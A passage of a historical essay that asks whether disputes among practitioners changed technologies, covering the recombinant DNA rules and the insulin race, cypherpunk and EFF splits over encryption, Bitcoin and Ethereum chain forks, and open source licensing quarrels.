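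The groups could have obtained the gene in several ways. One was to cut up a person's entire DNA, put the fragments into bacteria and search for the one containing the gene. Another was to start from messenger RNA, the copy a cell makes of an active gene, and use an enzyme to turn it back into DNA, called complementary DNA, or cDNA. Chemists could also build the gene by joining its letters in the right order.

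The NIH treated these routes very differently. Natural human genes required P4 containment, which very few places in the world could offer, while rat genes could be handled in a P3 laboratory. Genes that chemists had built fell outside the guidelines because the NIH was worried about unknown fragments of animal or viral DNA, and the full sequence of a synthetic gene is known.

| Group | Source of the human gene | Containment | Where the group tried | Result in 1978 |
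|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genentech and City of Hope | Chemical synthesis | Ordinary precautions | A rented warehouse in South San Francisco, and a hospital near Los Angeles | Human insulin on 24 August |
| Harvard, with money from Biogen | cDNA | P4 | Porton Down, a British military laboratory | Failed: contaminated samples |
| UCSF, with money from Eli Lilly | cDNA | P4 in the United States, slightly laxer rules in France | A Lilly laboratory in France | Failed: contaminated samples |

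UCSF took the early lead. In the first weeks of 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher, cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid called pBR322. The NIH's committee had approved this plasmid but the director had not yet certified it, and Ullrich apparently did not know the difference between approval and certification. His laboratory learned of the mistake on 4 February but kept studying the clones until March. Ullrich destroyed them on 19 March and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. His laboratory chiefs announced the result on 23 May without mentioning the first attempt, which *Science* revealed in September. The uncertified plasmid was the safer of the two. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

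Ullrich had put a rat gene into bacteria, but the bacteria did not make insulin from it. In 1978, Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard got bacteria to make and secrete rat insulin. Gilbert then took three colleagues to Porton Down for a month to repeat the experiment with human material. They discovered only after much work that their samples had become contaminated while they were preparing to travel, and they ran out of time.

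Genentech, which Boyer founded in April 1976 with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson, planned to make genes chemically instead. Early in 1977 it hired two City of Hope scientists, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, to do this. They began with somatostatin, a hormone of only 14 amino acids. Three DNA letters specify each amino acid, so the gene needed 42 letters plus a few signals. By August 1977 bacteria were making the hormone.

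Insulin is larger but still small. It consists of two linked chains totaling 51 amino acids, or 153 letters of DNA. The team built a gene for each chain and put the two genes into separate bacteria. They joined each chain to a large bacterial protein with a link they could later cut to free the chain. They then purified the chains and combined them in a test tube. The final stage went faster after Swanson sent two of Genentech's scientists to City of Hope and told them not to come back until they had finished. *How to produce ‘marketable and profitable results for the company’*, a study of a later biotechnology drug, dates Genentech's announcement of its success to 6 September 1978. Genentech also signed an agreement with Lilly to develop the insulin.

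### Did the rules pick the winner?

Yi argues that the guidelines on recombinant DNA helped to redirect genetic engineering. He says Boyer turned to synthetic genes because he was reluctant to work in a P4 laboratory and had seen breaches of the rules derail other projects. The breaches are a doubtful motive, because UCSF discovered its own breach in the same month that Yi gives for Boyer's approach to City of Hope. The P4 requirement is more convincing, and Riggs supports it in a first-hand account, recalling that the recombinant DNA controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". As a private company, Genentech could have ignored the guidelines, but its first investment paid for experiments in Boyer's university laboratory, where they did apply.

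The rules did not create the synthetic route, however. Riggs, Itakura and members of Boyer's laboratory had made and cloned a short piece of bacterial DNA together before Genentech paid them. The chemist Har Gobind Khorana had announced a complete artificial gene in 1976, after nine years of work by 24 postdoctoral researchers, and journalists immediately suggested making one for insulin. Itakura cut the time for such work from years to weeks. He and Riggs had asked the NIH to fund the somatostatin project, but it turned them down. Genentech's investors funded it instead, as outside backers had funded spinoff firms in the car and semiconductor industries.

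Stern gives a rival explanation that does not depend on the rules. University scientists wanted to know how cells use their genes, and they could learn something about that from cDNA, while a synthetic gene merely copies a known sequence. Gilbert described insulin as one application of his laboratory's general research. He was also training students, and he lost months on a graduate student's failed approach before recruiting a more experienced researcher. At UCSF, Ullrich had fallen out with his laboratory chief and left to join Genentech. The company had one goal and would probably have gone bankrupt if it had failed.

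If the NIH had treated human genes like rat genes, Genentech would, at a rough guess, still have had a good chance of making human insulin first, though a smaller one. Gilbert's group had a working method by the summer of 1978 and could have tried it at home or nearby, with no trip to spoil the samples. Stern thinks that success at Porton Down might have produced human insulin at about the same time as Genentech. UCSF would have had more than a year after its rat work to attempt the human gene, but it had not yet got bacteria to make even rat insulin, and Stern notes that its insulin work was the least commercial of the three. Genentech would also have been closer to a product, because its method allowed chemists to harvest pure insulin and Gilbert's did not yet.

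Genentech had other reasons to use a synthetic gene, but the rules probably strengthened that choice, and they badly handicapped its rivals. The redirection was real but limited, affecting the method and the winner more than the product, since any of the three groups would have produced human insulin from bacteria. The universities' preferred route was closed only briefly, and both university groups kept working on the gene. By late 1979 scientists had isolated and sequenced the natural human version. Genentech's advantage lasted longer, because Riggs and Itakura's patents on using synthetic genes became fundamental to the industry, and Lilly's version of the drug held over 60 per cent of the American insulin market by the mid-1990s.

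The split among biologists affected the direction of genetic engineering only indirectly. The P4 requirement for human genes came out of a compromise that most of the field accepted, and the NIH wrote it before Cambridge's review board had met. Watson's side tried to prevent the guidelines and Science for the People tried to widen them, but neither succeeded. King stayed at MIT for the rest of his career, although some colleagues walked past him for years without saying hello. Despite their bitterness, the two sides continued to work at the same universities, with the same funders and under the same rules.

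The pause of 1974 and 1975 may also have helped synthetic genes. While cloning was paused, chemists and biologists made fast progress in building and sequencing genes, and a new method from Gilbert's laboratory made sequencing about ten times faster. Brian Arthur's model would predict something like this, since a rival technique gains ground while the leading one is delayed. But Khorana had started building genes years before anyone proposed a moratorium, so the effect was probably small.

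### Why the rules loosened and the laws failed

In 1977 Congress seemed certain to legislate on recombinant DNA, and by the following year its members had introduced 16 bills. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an eleven-member national commission, made up mostly of nonscientists, to license laboratories. Another proposal would have punished violations with fines of up to $50,000 and prison. Supporters of legislation pointed out that the existing guidelines did not cover private industry.

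None of the bills to regulate recombinant DNA research passed. Scientists who had raised the alarm in 1974 lobbied hard against legislation, and Berg told Congress that controlling the content of research would discourage young people from entering the field. Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill in September 1977, and later versions grew weaker until Congress gave up in 1980. The NIH guidelines helped the scientists' case because they let politicians believe the research was already being overseen.

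The evidence had also changed. In February 1978 Berg drafted but never published a revision of his original letter. In it he wrote that more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA had found no sign of harm, and that this had "strikingly altered our assessment". Biologists now had the weakened *E. coli*, and some of the feared experiments had been deliberately carried out in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, with reassuring results. Biologists had also discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain introns, stretches that a cell must cut out of its RNA before making a protein. Bacteria seemed to lack the machinery to do this, so a stray fragment of animal DNA was unlikely to work inside them.

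Commercial hopes also favored looser rules. Politicians could weigh the promise of recombinant insulin against a danger that had not appeared. The NIH began to relax its guidelines late in 1978, moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern in January 1980, and made the rules voluntary in 1981. Watson could say that he had been right about the danger, but in 1975 he too had lacked the evidence for it.

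### What the participants and historians concluded

Berg's opinion of his own part varied. When a television interviewer asked him in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he said it had been the right thing to do at the time, but he did not know what he would say if he had to do it over again. That year he also described the episode to a senator as "nightmarish and disastrous". Later in life he was proud of it. "We bungled things," he said. "But we built some sort of edifice." Baltimore said early in 2025, the year he died, that things would have been much worse if the scientists had not acted as they did. Neither man could test that belief, but the sequence of events makes it plausible that scientists who had already written rules were better placed to argue against laws. Scientists have looked back to Asilomar ever since, including in disputes over research on dangerous viruses.

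Historians who returned to the subject for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025 focused more on how the rules affected the biotechnology business than on whether the scientists had behaved responsibly. Yi concludes that the outcome of the insulin race "might have been different" without Asilomar, and that the moratorium was too blunt to deal with the patents and companies already forming around the technique. He also points out that some scientists lost out. Mertz gave up her cloning experiment for safety's sake, and neither she nor Morrow received legal credit as an inventor of recombinant DNA.

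Scheffler concludes that local rules helped the industry grow around Boston. When Biogen looked for an American laboratory in 1980, its scientists insisted on being near Harvard and MIT, and its managers noted that Cambridge had already been through its dispute while the neighbouring towns were still unpredictable. Biogen helped revive the city's ordinance, which the council had accidentally repealed in 1978, and accepted inspections and fees. Its competitor Genetics Institute tried Somerville, which had no ordinance, but gave up when residents objected and the city considered a ban. It then opened in Boston, met more protests, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. By 2024 ninety communities in the area had their own rules.

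The case that the dispute influenced where companies settled within greater Boston is strong, but the case that it explains why the industry grew there at all is weaker. Biogen wanted to be close to the universities whatever the rules were, and the Californian firms did well by choosing towns that scrutinized them less. Vellucci changed his mind. At the opening of Biogen's pilot plant, he joked that the firm's treasurer was already taking the tax payments to the city offices.

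## Did divisions among the cypherpunks shape encryption and digital money?

The Cambridge council could delay a genetic experiment because biologists needed a special laboratory in the city. Writing encryption software takes only a personal computer, and its author can distribute copies worldwide overnight. Gatekeepers therefore have little power over it, and a faction can easily break away. If splits often change the direction of technologies, they should do so with encryption.

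Older ciphers use the same secret key to lock and unlock a message, so two people must find a safe way to share the key before they can write to each other. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a solution, public-key encryption, in which each person has two mathematically linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key unlocks it, and nobody can practically work out the private key from the public one. The owner can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that did all this on a home computer.

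### Two ideas of what encryption was for

In September 1992 Tim May, a former Intel engineer, and Eric Hughes, a mathematician, gathered a group of programmers in northern California. The group soon called themselves cypherpunks and started a mailing list on a computer belonging to John Gilmore, an early Sun Microsystems employee who had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, in 1990.

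At the first meeting, May read out *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988), which opens, "A specter is haunting the modern world, the specter of crypto anarchy." May explained in the *Cyphernomicon*, a 1994 compilation of questions and answers, that the echo of Marx was deliberate. May's email signature listed what encryption would bring, from digital money to black markets and the "collapse of governments". If that was the goal, the law hardly mattered, because people could put their dealings out of its reach.

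Others saw encryption as a civil liberty. Hughes, in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, called privacy "necessary for an open society in the electronic age" and treated freedom of speech as even more fundamental. The EFF meant to defend these freedoms through the courts and the legislature. Hughes also supplied the slogan that united the two strands, "Cypherpunks write code", and many people belonged to both. They wanted everyone to have strong encryption, and disagreed mainly about whether to bargain with the government to get it.

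### The wiretap bill that broke up the EFF

From 1992 the FBI pressed for a law requiring telephone companies to build digital networks that police could still tap. The EFF helped to stop the early versions, as did Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Don Edwards. In 1994 Leahy and Edwards concluded that some bill would pass that year and asked the EFF to help draft a narrower one. The EFF's policy director, Jerry Berman, did the negotiating. In August the EFF said that it remained "deeply troubled" by the idea but thought the new draft much less intrusive.

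Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act that October. Garfinkel (1994), in the Boston Globe report *Cyberspace confrontation*, credits the EFF with keeping the internet and other online services out of the law. The EFF also got rid of a clause that would have let police tap lines remotely without the telephone company knowing. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center opposed the law anyway. The center's director, Marc Rotenberg, pointed out that the telephone companies had won more than $500 million of public money for the changes the law required, and alleged that the EFF had dropped its objections when they did. May had already complained in the *Cyphernomicon* of a deal made in secret by Congress, the telecoms industry and "EFF-type lobbying groups".

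The EFF's board fired Berman the same month. Meeks (1994), in *Changes in the Wind At EFF*, reported that the board blamed poor management but also felt that insider bargaining had taken the group away from its roots. Berman called the report of a firing "baloney". By December he had founded the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and taken the EFF's whole policy staff there. AT&T, Bell Atlantic, Nynex, Apple and Microsoft gave it seed money. All but Nynex had been major donors to the EFF in 1993, when they gave $235,000, more than a fifth of its contributions.

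The split could not have affected the wiretap law, which the president had signed before the CDT existed. It is less clear whether the bargaining did. Farrell (1994) told the cypherpunks that Edwards had said there would be no bill without Berman, which would mean that the EFF had made the law possible. But Edwards had reason to flatter an ally and had earlier thought a bill inevitable, so I would not rely on either remark.

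The EFF's main achievement was the exclusion of the internet, which lasted until 2005, when the Federal Communications Commission extended the duty to broadband providers and to internet telephone services connected to the ordinary network. The Act also left alone any encryption customers applied themselves. The FBI had hoped for more. According to MIT OpenCourseWare (2005), declassified papers show that officials had planned since 1991 to use the wiretap law as "a beachhead we can exploit for the encryption fix", which Congress never passed.

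The split left the two groups with different specialities. Berman's centre lobbied in Washington, while the EFF put more of its effort into the courts.

### The fight over the mailing list

By early 1997 the cypherpunks' list had nearly 2,000 subscribers and carried more than 100 messages a day, many of them insults. The programmer Perry Metzger gave up on it in October 1996. In *Swan song* (1996), he told the others that "Cypherpunks WRITE CODE, damn it!" and promised a new, tightly run list on cryptography and its politics. A few weeks later Gilmore removed a subscriber who would not stop posting personal attacks. McCullagh (1996), in *Cypher-Censored*, called the removal ironic because Gilmore was famous for saying that the internet treats censorship as damage and routes around it.

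*Sandy and I will run a cypherpunks "moderation" experiment in Jan* (Gilmore, 1997) announced in January a one-month trial in which Sandy Sandfort, another member, would read every message and pass on only the civil ones. Anyone who objected could switch to an unedited list, and a third list would carry only the rejected messages.

May unsubscribed within an hour of reading this. In *My Departure, Moderation, and "Ownership of the List"*, May (1997) accepted that Gilmore could do anything with his own machine, but denied that this made him the group's owner, just as a church that lends its hall to a Boy Scout troop does not own the troop. May did not object to people offering filtered selections for others to choose, as several members already did, but did object to making the filtered version the main list without asking anyone.

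Gilmore tired of the criticism, and on 11 February he gave members ten days to find another host for the list. "I'm clearly not the right person to host the list," he told McCullagh (1997), in *A List Goes Down In Flames*. By then about 700 people had left. In *Re: Moderation experiment almost over* (1997), one subscriber announced that work had already begun on a network of linked servers, so that no single owner could shut the list down again. The old address remained in operation until November 2001, when Gilmore closed it too, according to Rodger (2001), in *R.I.P. Cypherpunks*.

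The quarrel, though bitter, has left almost no trace in the technology. In March 1997, weeks after the eviction, the British cryptographer Adam Back announced Hashcash on the cypherpunks' list. To deter spam, it made a sender's computer do a small, checkable amount of work before sending an email. In 1998 Wei Dai, another subscriber, proposed a digital currency called b-money. Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, cited both and announced the design in October 2008 on the cryptography list that Metzger ran. That list was a breakaway forum, but Nakamoto could have posted the same paper in many other places.

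### The extra key in PGP

In 1997 Zimmermann's company, PGP Inc, added a feature called Corporate Message Recovery to its business product. PGP encrypts each message with a new random key, then encrypts that key with the recipient's public key. It can also encrypt a copy of the random key for someone else. The new feature let users attach a signed request to their public keys, asking senders to do this for a third party such as an employer. A separate program on the employer's mail server could reject messages sent without the extra copy.

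In *What's really in PGP 5.5?*, the company's chief scientist defended the feature (Callas, 1997). He argued that businesses would not trust their most valuable data to encryption if one forgotten passphrase could destroy it, and that some already kept copies of their employees' private keys, which was worse. The feature was voluntary, the sender got a warning, and the free version of PGP could not create such requests. Callas said that the FBI had looked at it and found that it met none of the bureau's needs.

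Back thought this missed the point. The cypherpunks' great fear was a law giving the government access to everyone's keys. In *Why corporate message recovery IS gak compliant*, Back (1997) called PGP 5.5 a ready-made system for such access, which Congress would only have to make compulsory. He accepted that a company needs a way into its own stored files, but argued that keys for messages in transit should be wiped after use, because nobody needs to recover a message while it is being sent. His objection most relevant to the technology's future concerned OpenPGP, a public standard for compatible programs that PGP Inc was helping to write. He warned that if the standard included the recovery feature, less scrupulous firms could build on it.

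The critics largely won that point. Grigg (2005) recalled that the working group compromised by leaving the feature undocumented, and pgpkeys.eu's *OpenPGP Reserved Code Points* shows that its slot in the standard is now only a placeholder. The free program GnuPG never implemented the feature and labels requests for it "Big Brother's key (ignored)".

The participants still disagree about how real the danger was. Grigg said that Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, had cited the feature to Congress as proof that compulsory access was possible. Callas (2005) called this completely false and said the FBI hated the feature because people could easily get round it. Back (2005), in *Freeh testimony mentioning ADK*, insisted from memory that Grigg was right. Nobody in the exchange produced a transcript, but Back (1997) complained that October about government statements on the usefulness of PGP 5.5,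 which suggests that officials had said something similar.

Zimmermann (2000), in *ADK bug in PGP*, wrote that the ADK feature had had "absolutely zero impact" on surveillance and that its critics' predictions had been wrong. But the critics had warned about what would happen if a law made the feature compulsory, and there was no such law. Zimmermann was also writing to explain an embarrassing flaw. Ralf Senderek, a German researcher, had found that some versions of PGP would act on a request attached to a key without its owner's signature. Zimmermann's engineers found no forged requests on the public key servers, but the feature had weakened the product in a way that neither side had foreseen.

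This dispute did change a design in a small way. For about 25 years, most free OpenPGP software had no way to request that messages also be encrypted for a second reader. GnuPG then added one for much the same business reasons that Callas had given, as its *ADSK* (2023) explains. Wevers (2023) wrote in *ADK's* that GnuPG had "finally caved in to the backdoor demands."

A later quarrel split the standard. Former GnuPG developers had started a rival program, Sequoia, and in September 2022 GnuPG announced that it would follow an earlier draft of the next standard instead of the version the working group had agreed on. The group renumbered its formats to avoid clashes, according to *OpenPGP*, and GnuPG's founder, Werner Koch, launched a competing specification called LibrePGP. aheinecke (2025), writing on GnuPG's website, considers the old standard "basically done" and says that competition produced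 a rift instead of innovation. In May 2026 GnuPG still did not support the new standard, according to *PGP and GnuPG specifications*. As a result, people using the two camps' newest formats may be unable to read each other's messages.

### What defeated Clipper and the export rules

These disputes seem minor beside the two victories that put strong encryption into ordinary products. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a strong secret cipher while two government agencies each held half of a key to every chip. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block containing a 16-bit checksum and the key for that call, encrypted so that police who had obtained the chip's key could read it. The receiving chip would not work unless the checksum was correct.

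Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories tested a version of the system in 1994. Its 16-bit checksum had 65,536 possible values, so a random block would pass about once in that many tries. Finding one took 42 minutes on average with Blaze's equipment. Two people could then use the government's cipher while the police recovered a useless key. The delay made the trick impractical for telephone calls but not for email. The finding reached the front page of the New York Times and embarrassed officials who had called the design sound.

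Clipper would probably have failed for lack of buyers even without Blaze. In a Time/CNN poll that year, 80 per cent of Americans opposed it. Few private customers bought the telephones, and foreign customers had no reason to want a device that the US government could unlock. The EFF, May's followers and the computer industry all opposed the chip, so a split among them cannot explain its defeat.

Export controls lasted longer. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and in practice let firms export only weak versions with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. Netscape therefore sold one browser to Americans and a weaker one to everyone else. In 1995, after a challenge on the cypherpunks' list, the French student Damien Doligez used idle workstations to decrypt a message encrypted with the weaker version in eight days. Companies that wanted foreign customers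 to enter credit card numbers now had a reason to lobby against the rules.

The courts also pressed the government to loosen its export rules on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed an export licence to publish an encryption program, and sued the government in February 1995 with the EFF's support. A district judge held in 1996 that source code is speech, and a federal appeals panel agreed in May 1999. The full court withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case, but the administration announced looser rules in September 1999 and brought them in in January 2000. By then a majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to loosen the rules.

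The spread of PGP among businesses, helped by the recovery feature, may have added to the pressure, as Zimmermann suspects, but online commerce and foreign competitors were much larger forces. The best evidence that the EFF's split had an effect is that Bernstein's suit began two months after Berman left, when the group was turning from bargaining to litigation. However, Gilmore had long wanted to fight the export rules in court and might have done so even if Berman had stayed.

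### Bitcoin and the size of a block

Digital money is a better test, because a blockchain can split in two with both halves still running. Bitcoin's ledger is stored on thousands of computers called nodes. About every ten minutes, a miner adds a block of new payments. To do so, the miner's machines must guess numbers until one gives the block a digital fingerprint, or hash, below a set target. Hashing power is the number of guesses per second. Nodes reject any block that breaks the rules, and otherwise follow the chain with the most work behind it.

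Anyone can copy the software and change its rules, which programmers call a fork. A soft fork tightens the rules, so nodes running the old software still accept the new blocks. A hard fork allows something that old nodes reject. If some users refuse to follow it, the chain splits, and everyone who owned coins before the split owns the same number on each chain.

Nakamoto had limited blocks to one megabyte. A typical payment takes up 250 to 500 bytes, so a block holds 2,000 to 4,000 payments, or three to seven a second worldwide. As blocks filled up, some developers and miners wanted a larger limit to keep payments cheap. Most developers of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, answered that larger blocks would make a node more expensive to run, so fewer people could check what the miners did. Critics pointed out that several Core developers worked for Blockstream, a company led by Adam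 Back that sold ways of moving payments off the main chain.

Core's alternative, a soft fork called Segregated Witness or SegWit, moved signatures into a separate part of the block and counted them at a discount. Under its rule,

3 × (size without signatures) + (total size) ≤ 4 million bytes

Under SegWit, a block can hold 1.6 megabytes if signatures make up half of its data. SegWit also fixed a flaw that had hindered the Lightning Network, which settles many small payments off the blockchain.

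SegWit needed support from 95 per cent of blocks, but support stalled far below that. In the spring of 2017 some users announced that from 1 August their nodes would reject any block that did not signal for SegWit. In May a group of companies and miners agreed to adopt it and to double the block size later. Miners accepted SegWit in July. On 1 August, big-block advocates who distrusted the deal split off to create Bitcoin Cash, which allowed blocks of up to eight megabytes. SegWit took effect on Bitcoin three weeks later, and in November the organisers of the doubling dropped it for lack of agreement.

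SegWit had the support it needed before Bitcoin Cash existed, so the split did not cause SegWit's adoption. The split may have helped defeat the proposed doubling of the block size, because the people who most wanted bigger blocks had somewhere else to go (in Hirschman's terms, exit weakened voice). But most Bitcoin Core developers had always opposed the doubling, so it would have struggled anyway.

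### Ethereum and the stolen ether

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as payments, split over a theft. In 2016 investors put about $150 million of its currency, ether, into a program called the DAO, which was meant to work as a fund without managers. The DAO paid out withdrawals before it reduced the customer's balance. On 17 June an attacker used a program that started another withdrawal each time it received a payment. Because the balance had not yet changed, the DAO kept paying, and the attacker took 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million.

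Ethereum's leading developers proposed a hard fork that would move the money to a contract where investors could reclaim it. Opponents said that a ledger whose insiders can reverse a transaction is no better than a bank. Some also thought the money should stay where it was because the attacker had used the program as it was written. The fork went ahead on 20 July with the support of most miners, and few people expected the old chain to last. Four days later, the exchange Poloniex began trading the old chain's coins under the name Ethereum Classic. The exchange acted as an outside sponsor by giving miners a place to sell the coins they earned.

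| | Bitcoin Cash, compared with Bitcoin | Ethereum Classic, compared with Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price of one coin soon after the split | Over a quarter | About a quarter |
| Typical price of one coin in 2025 | About half of one per cent | About one per cent or less |
| Mining | About half of one per cent of Bitcoin's hashing power in 2025 | Still has miners; Ethereum has had none since 2022 |
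| Main design difference | Blocks of 32 megabytes or more, no SegWit | Mining and a capped supply |

Comparing the hashing power of the two Bitcoin chains adds little to comparing their prices, because both use the same machines and miners move between them until a unit of work earns the same on either. Price measures what buyers believe, and buyers have a reason to stay with the coin that other buyers hold. A branch that starts with fewer exchanges, shops and programmers will tend to lose even if its design is as good as its rival's, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

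The comparison also does not settle the original argument. Bitcoin Cash has room for far more payments than Bitcoin, but its blocks have usually held well under one megabyte. Nobody knows whether full 32-megabyte blocks would drive ordinary users away from running nodes, because there has never been enough traffic to fill them. Room for cheap payments was not enough to attract users, many of whom had turned to other currencies.

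Ethereum Classic preserved an older design, as the engineers who left Xerox did with their laser. It kept mining when Ethereum switched in 2022 to a system in which people who put up ether as a deposit check the blocks. The switch cut Ethereum's electricity use by over 99 per cent. Ethereum's developers had planned it since before the split, so losing the dissenters did not cause it. Many miners then moved their machines to Ethereum Classic. Its founders had cared most about keeping the record of transactions permanent, but its hashing power was so low that in 2019 and again in 2020 attackers gathered more than half of it and rewrote recent transactions. Few developers work on Ethereum Classic, and much of its software is adapted from Ethereum's.

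### Bitcoin's dispute over data

SegWit's discount contributed to Bitcoin's next dispute. A block made up almost entirely of signature data can approach four megabytes, and from 2023 people used that space to store pictures and text, known as inscriptions. In October 2025 Bitcoin Core also raised its default size limit for another method of attaching data, from 83 bytes to about 100,000. Its developers reasoned that miners accepted such data anyway, and that a strict limit drove people to hide it in fake payment addresses, which every node must store indefinitely. Luke Dashjr, who maintains a rival version called Bitcoin Knots, regarded the data as spam that burdened nodes and didn't belong in a payment system. By late 2025 about a fifth of the nodes visible on the network ran Knots.

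Core and Knots at first differed only over which unconfirmed transactions a node should pass on, so they shared one chain. That changed with BIP-110, a proposed soft fork that would temporarily limit non-financial data in blocks. Its supporters set a deadline of 8 August 2026, after which their nodes would reject any block that did not signal support, much as SegWit's supporters had threatened to do in 2017. In *Draft BIP*, Dashjr concedes that nearly all miners ignored the deadline, and calls their continued use of the old rules a "hostile hard fork".

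The supporters' own chain stalled. Bitcoin adjusts mining difficulty only every 2,016 blocks, to keep blocks about ten minutes apart. A branch with one per cent of the hashing power would produce a block about every 17 hours, so its first adjustment would come only after almost four years. Faridi (2026), in *BIP-110 Revival Push Brings Chain-Split And Replay Risks Back Into Focus*, also warned that the branch had no replay protection, so someone could copy a payment from one chain to the other and spend the owner's coins there as well.

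Dashjr responded with a hard fork that replaced Bitcoin's hashing method with BLAKE2b, which existing mining chips cannot compute. Chae (2026), reporting for the Korean news site Wikitree on 1 September, wrote that Dashjr had left the mining pool Ocean to go ahead with the fork, and that no exchange or wallet yet supported the new coin. Dashjr writes in his draft that the fork has since taken place and that it also lowered the block size limit. Bitcoin Cash and Ethereum Classic were each trading on an exchange within days, and without one the new chain's miners have no obvious place to sell the coins they earn. Bitcoin's rules have not changed, and Core's looser default remains in place.

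## What did open source licensing splits change in software?

Bitcoin Cash and Ethereum Classic could break away because the original developers had let anybody copy their software. Much other software, including web servers and the Linux operating system, comes with the same permission, granted through a copyright licence.

Copyright law normally stops people from copying or changing a program without its author's consent. An open source licence gives everyone that consent in advance, and most such licences are either permissive or copyleft. Permissive licences, such as the BSD and MIT licences, require little more than credit to the authors, so a company can build the code into a product and keep its own additions secret. Copyleft licences also let people change and sell the program, but anyone who distributes a modified version must supply its source code, the form that programmers write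 and edit, under the same licence. The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which Richard Stallman wrote in 1989 for the GNU project, his effort to build a complete operating system that users could study, change and share.

Both kinds make it easy to leave, which in Klepper and Thompson's model makes a split more likely. Dissenting programmers can start with a complete, working product, because the old leaders cannot withdraw permission for versions already released. The dissenters can't copy the project's name, its users or the other developers' time. *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* (Robles and González-Barahona, 2012) therefore counts a project as a fork only if it has a new name, its own branch of the code, its own website and servers, and a separate group of developers.

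The licence also affects whether the two sides of a fork can keep sharing code. If the program is under the GPL, each side can use the other's published improvements. If it is under a permissive licence, one side can make its version proprietary and still use the other's code.

### Free software and open source

Stallman's Free Software Foundation (FSF) treated the right to change software as a moral issue. In January 1998 Netscape, which was losing the browser market to Microsoft, announced that it would publish its browser's source code. Eric Raymond, a programmer who had written about how Linux developers worked, met several others in Palo Alto on 3 February to discuss how to use the opportunity. One of them, Christine Peterson, suggested the phrase "open source". Later that month Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI) to promote the term.

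Raymond thought that the word "free" confused people, because it can refer to price or to liberty, and that it made executives nervous. He wanted to persuade companies by arguing that software becomes more reliable when many people can inspect and repair it. Stallman welcomed reliable software but thought this argument left out the main point, that people who cannot change a program are controlled by whoever can. He feared that users who learned to care only about quality would give up their freedom as soon as a proprietary product worked better. Perens partly came around to Stallman's view. He left the OSI in 1999 and wrote that it was time to talk about free software again.

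The split between the free software and open source camps created separate institutions but hardly any competing software. Perens adapted the OSI's Open Source Definition from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, and the two camps accept nearly all the same licences, including the GPL. Programmers from both camps kept working on the same projects.

The new name may have made companies more willing to adopt the software. IBM began supporting the Apache web server in 1998 and later promised to spend a billion dollars on Linux. But Netscape had made its decision before the phrase existed, and Apache was already the most widely used web server. Companies had good reason to use software that worked and cost nothing, so the campaign probably sped up a change that had already begun. The campaign also gave the OSI some influence over how companies use the term. The OSI cannot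 stop anyone from releasing software, but companies that call a product open source are expected to meet its definition.

### Why Linux kept the old GPL

In 2006 the FSF was drafting version 3 of the GPL. Stallman wanted to stop a practice he called tivoisation, after the TiVo video recorder, which ran on Linux. TiVo published its modified source code, as version 2 required, but the recorder would run only software carrying the company's digital signature. Owners could change the program but could not run their version on the recorder. The draft required manufacturers of such devices to supply whatever users needed to install modified software.

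That September, ten maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, published a statement against the draft, *The Dangers and Problems with GPLv3* (Bottomley, Chehab and colleagues, 2006). They disliked such locks too, but argued that a licence should never restrict what people use software for. They thought people with competing aims could work on Linux together only because its licence did not restrict those aims. They also feared that a company might put its whole patent portfolio at risk just by offering a GPLv3 program on its website. They had found no problem in version 2 serious enough to justify a change, and they predicted the "Balkanisation" of open source as projects adopted incompatible licences.

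According to its covering note, *GPLv3 Position Statement* (Bottomley, Chehab and colleagues, 2006) gave only its signers' views, and other kernel developers held a wide range of opinions. Stallman's answer on the locks, relayed in Coughlan's (2006) message *Kernel developers' position on GPLv3*, was that the new licence did not forbid them but aimed "to provide an escape from the restrictions for those who want to escape".

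Linux might have kept version 2 of the GPL even if all the kernel's maintainers had liked version 3. Many GPL programs let users choose any later version of the licence, but Linux does not. Thousands of people had contributed to the kernel, and Szmidt (2006) pointed out in *Kernel developers' position on GPLv3* that changing its licence would take written permission from everyone who had contributed a legally significant amount of code.

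The FSF published version 3 of the GPL in June 2007, after narrowing the installation rule to consumer products, and moved its own programs to the new licence. Linux stayed on version 2, so makers of phones and televisions could keep using the kernel in locked devices. This affected who controls those devices more than how anyone designed the kernel. If Linux had changed its licence, manufacturers could have forked the last version under the old terms or adopted a permissively licensed system such as FreeBSD.

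The predicted Balkanisation happened only in part. Linux distributions still ship the kernel alongside GNU programs licensed under GPLv3, because these are separate works. But developers cannot copy code from a GPLv3 program into the kernel, and some companies began avoiding GPLv3 software altogether.

### Why Apple moved from GCC to LLVM

The best-known example is Apple, which in the early 2000s relied on GCC, the GNU project's compiler. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, usually in three stages. A front end reads the code and checks it for errors, an optimiser makes it more efficient, and a code generator writes the instructions.

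Chris Lattner began LLVM, a rival optimiser and code generator, at the University of Illinois in December 2000. *The Architecture of Open Source Applications (Volume 1)* explains that LLVM was a set of reusable libraries from the start, while the free compilers of the time were single large programs whose parts other software could hardly use. LLVM had a permissive licence.

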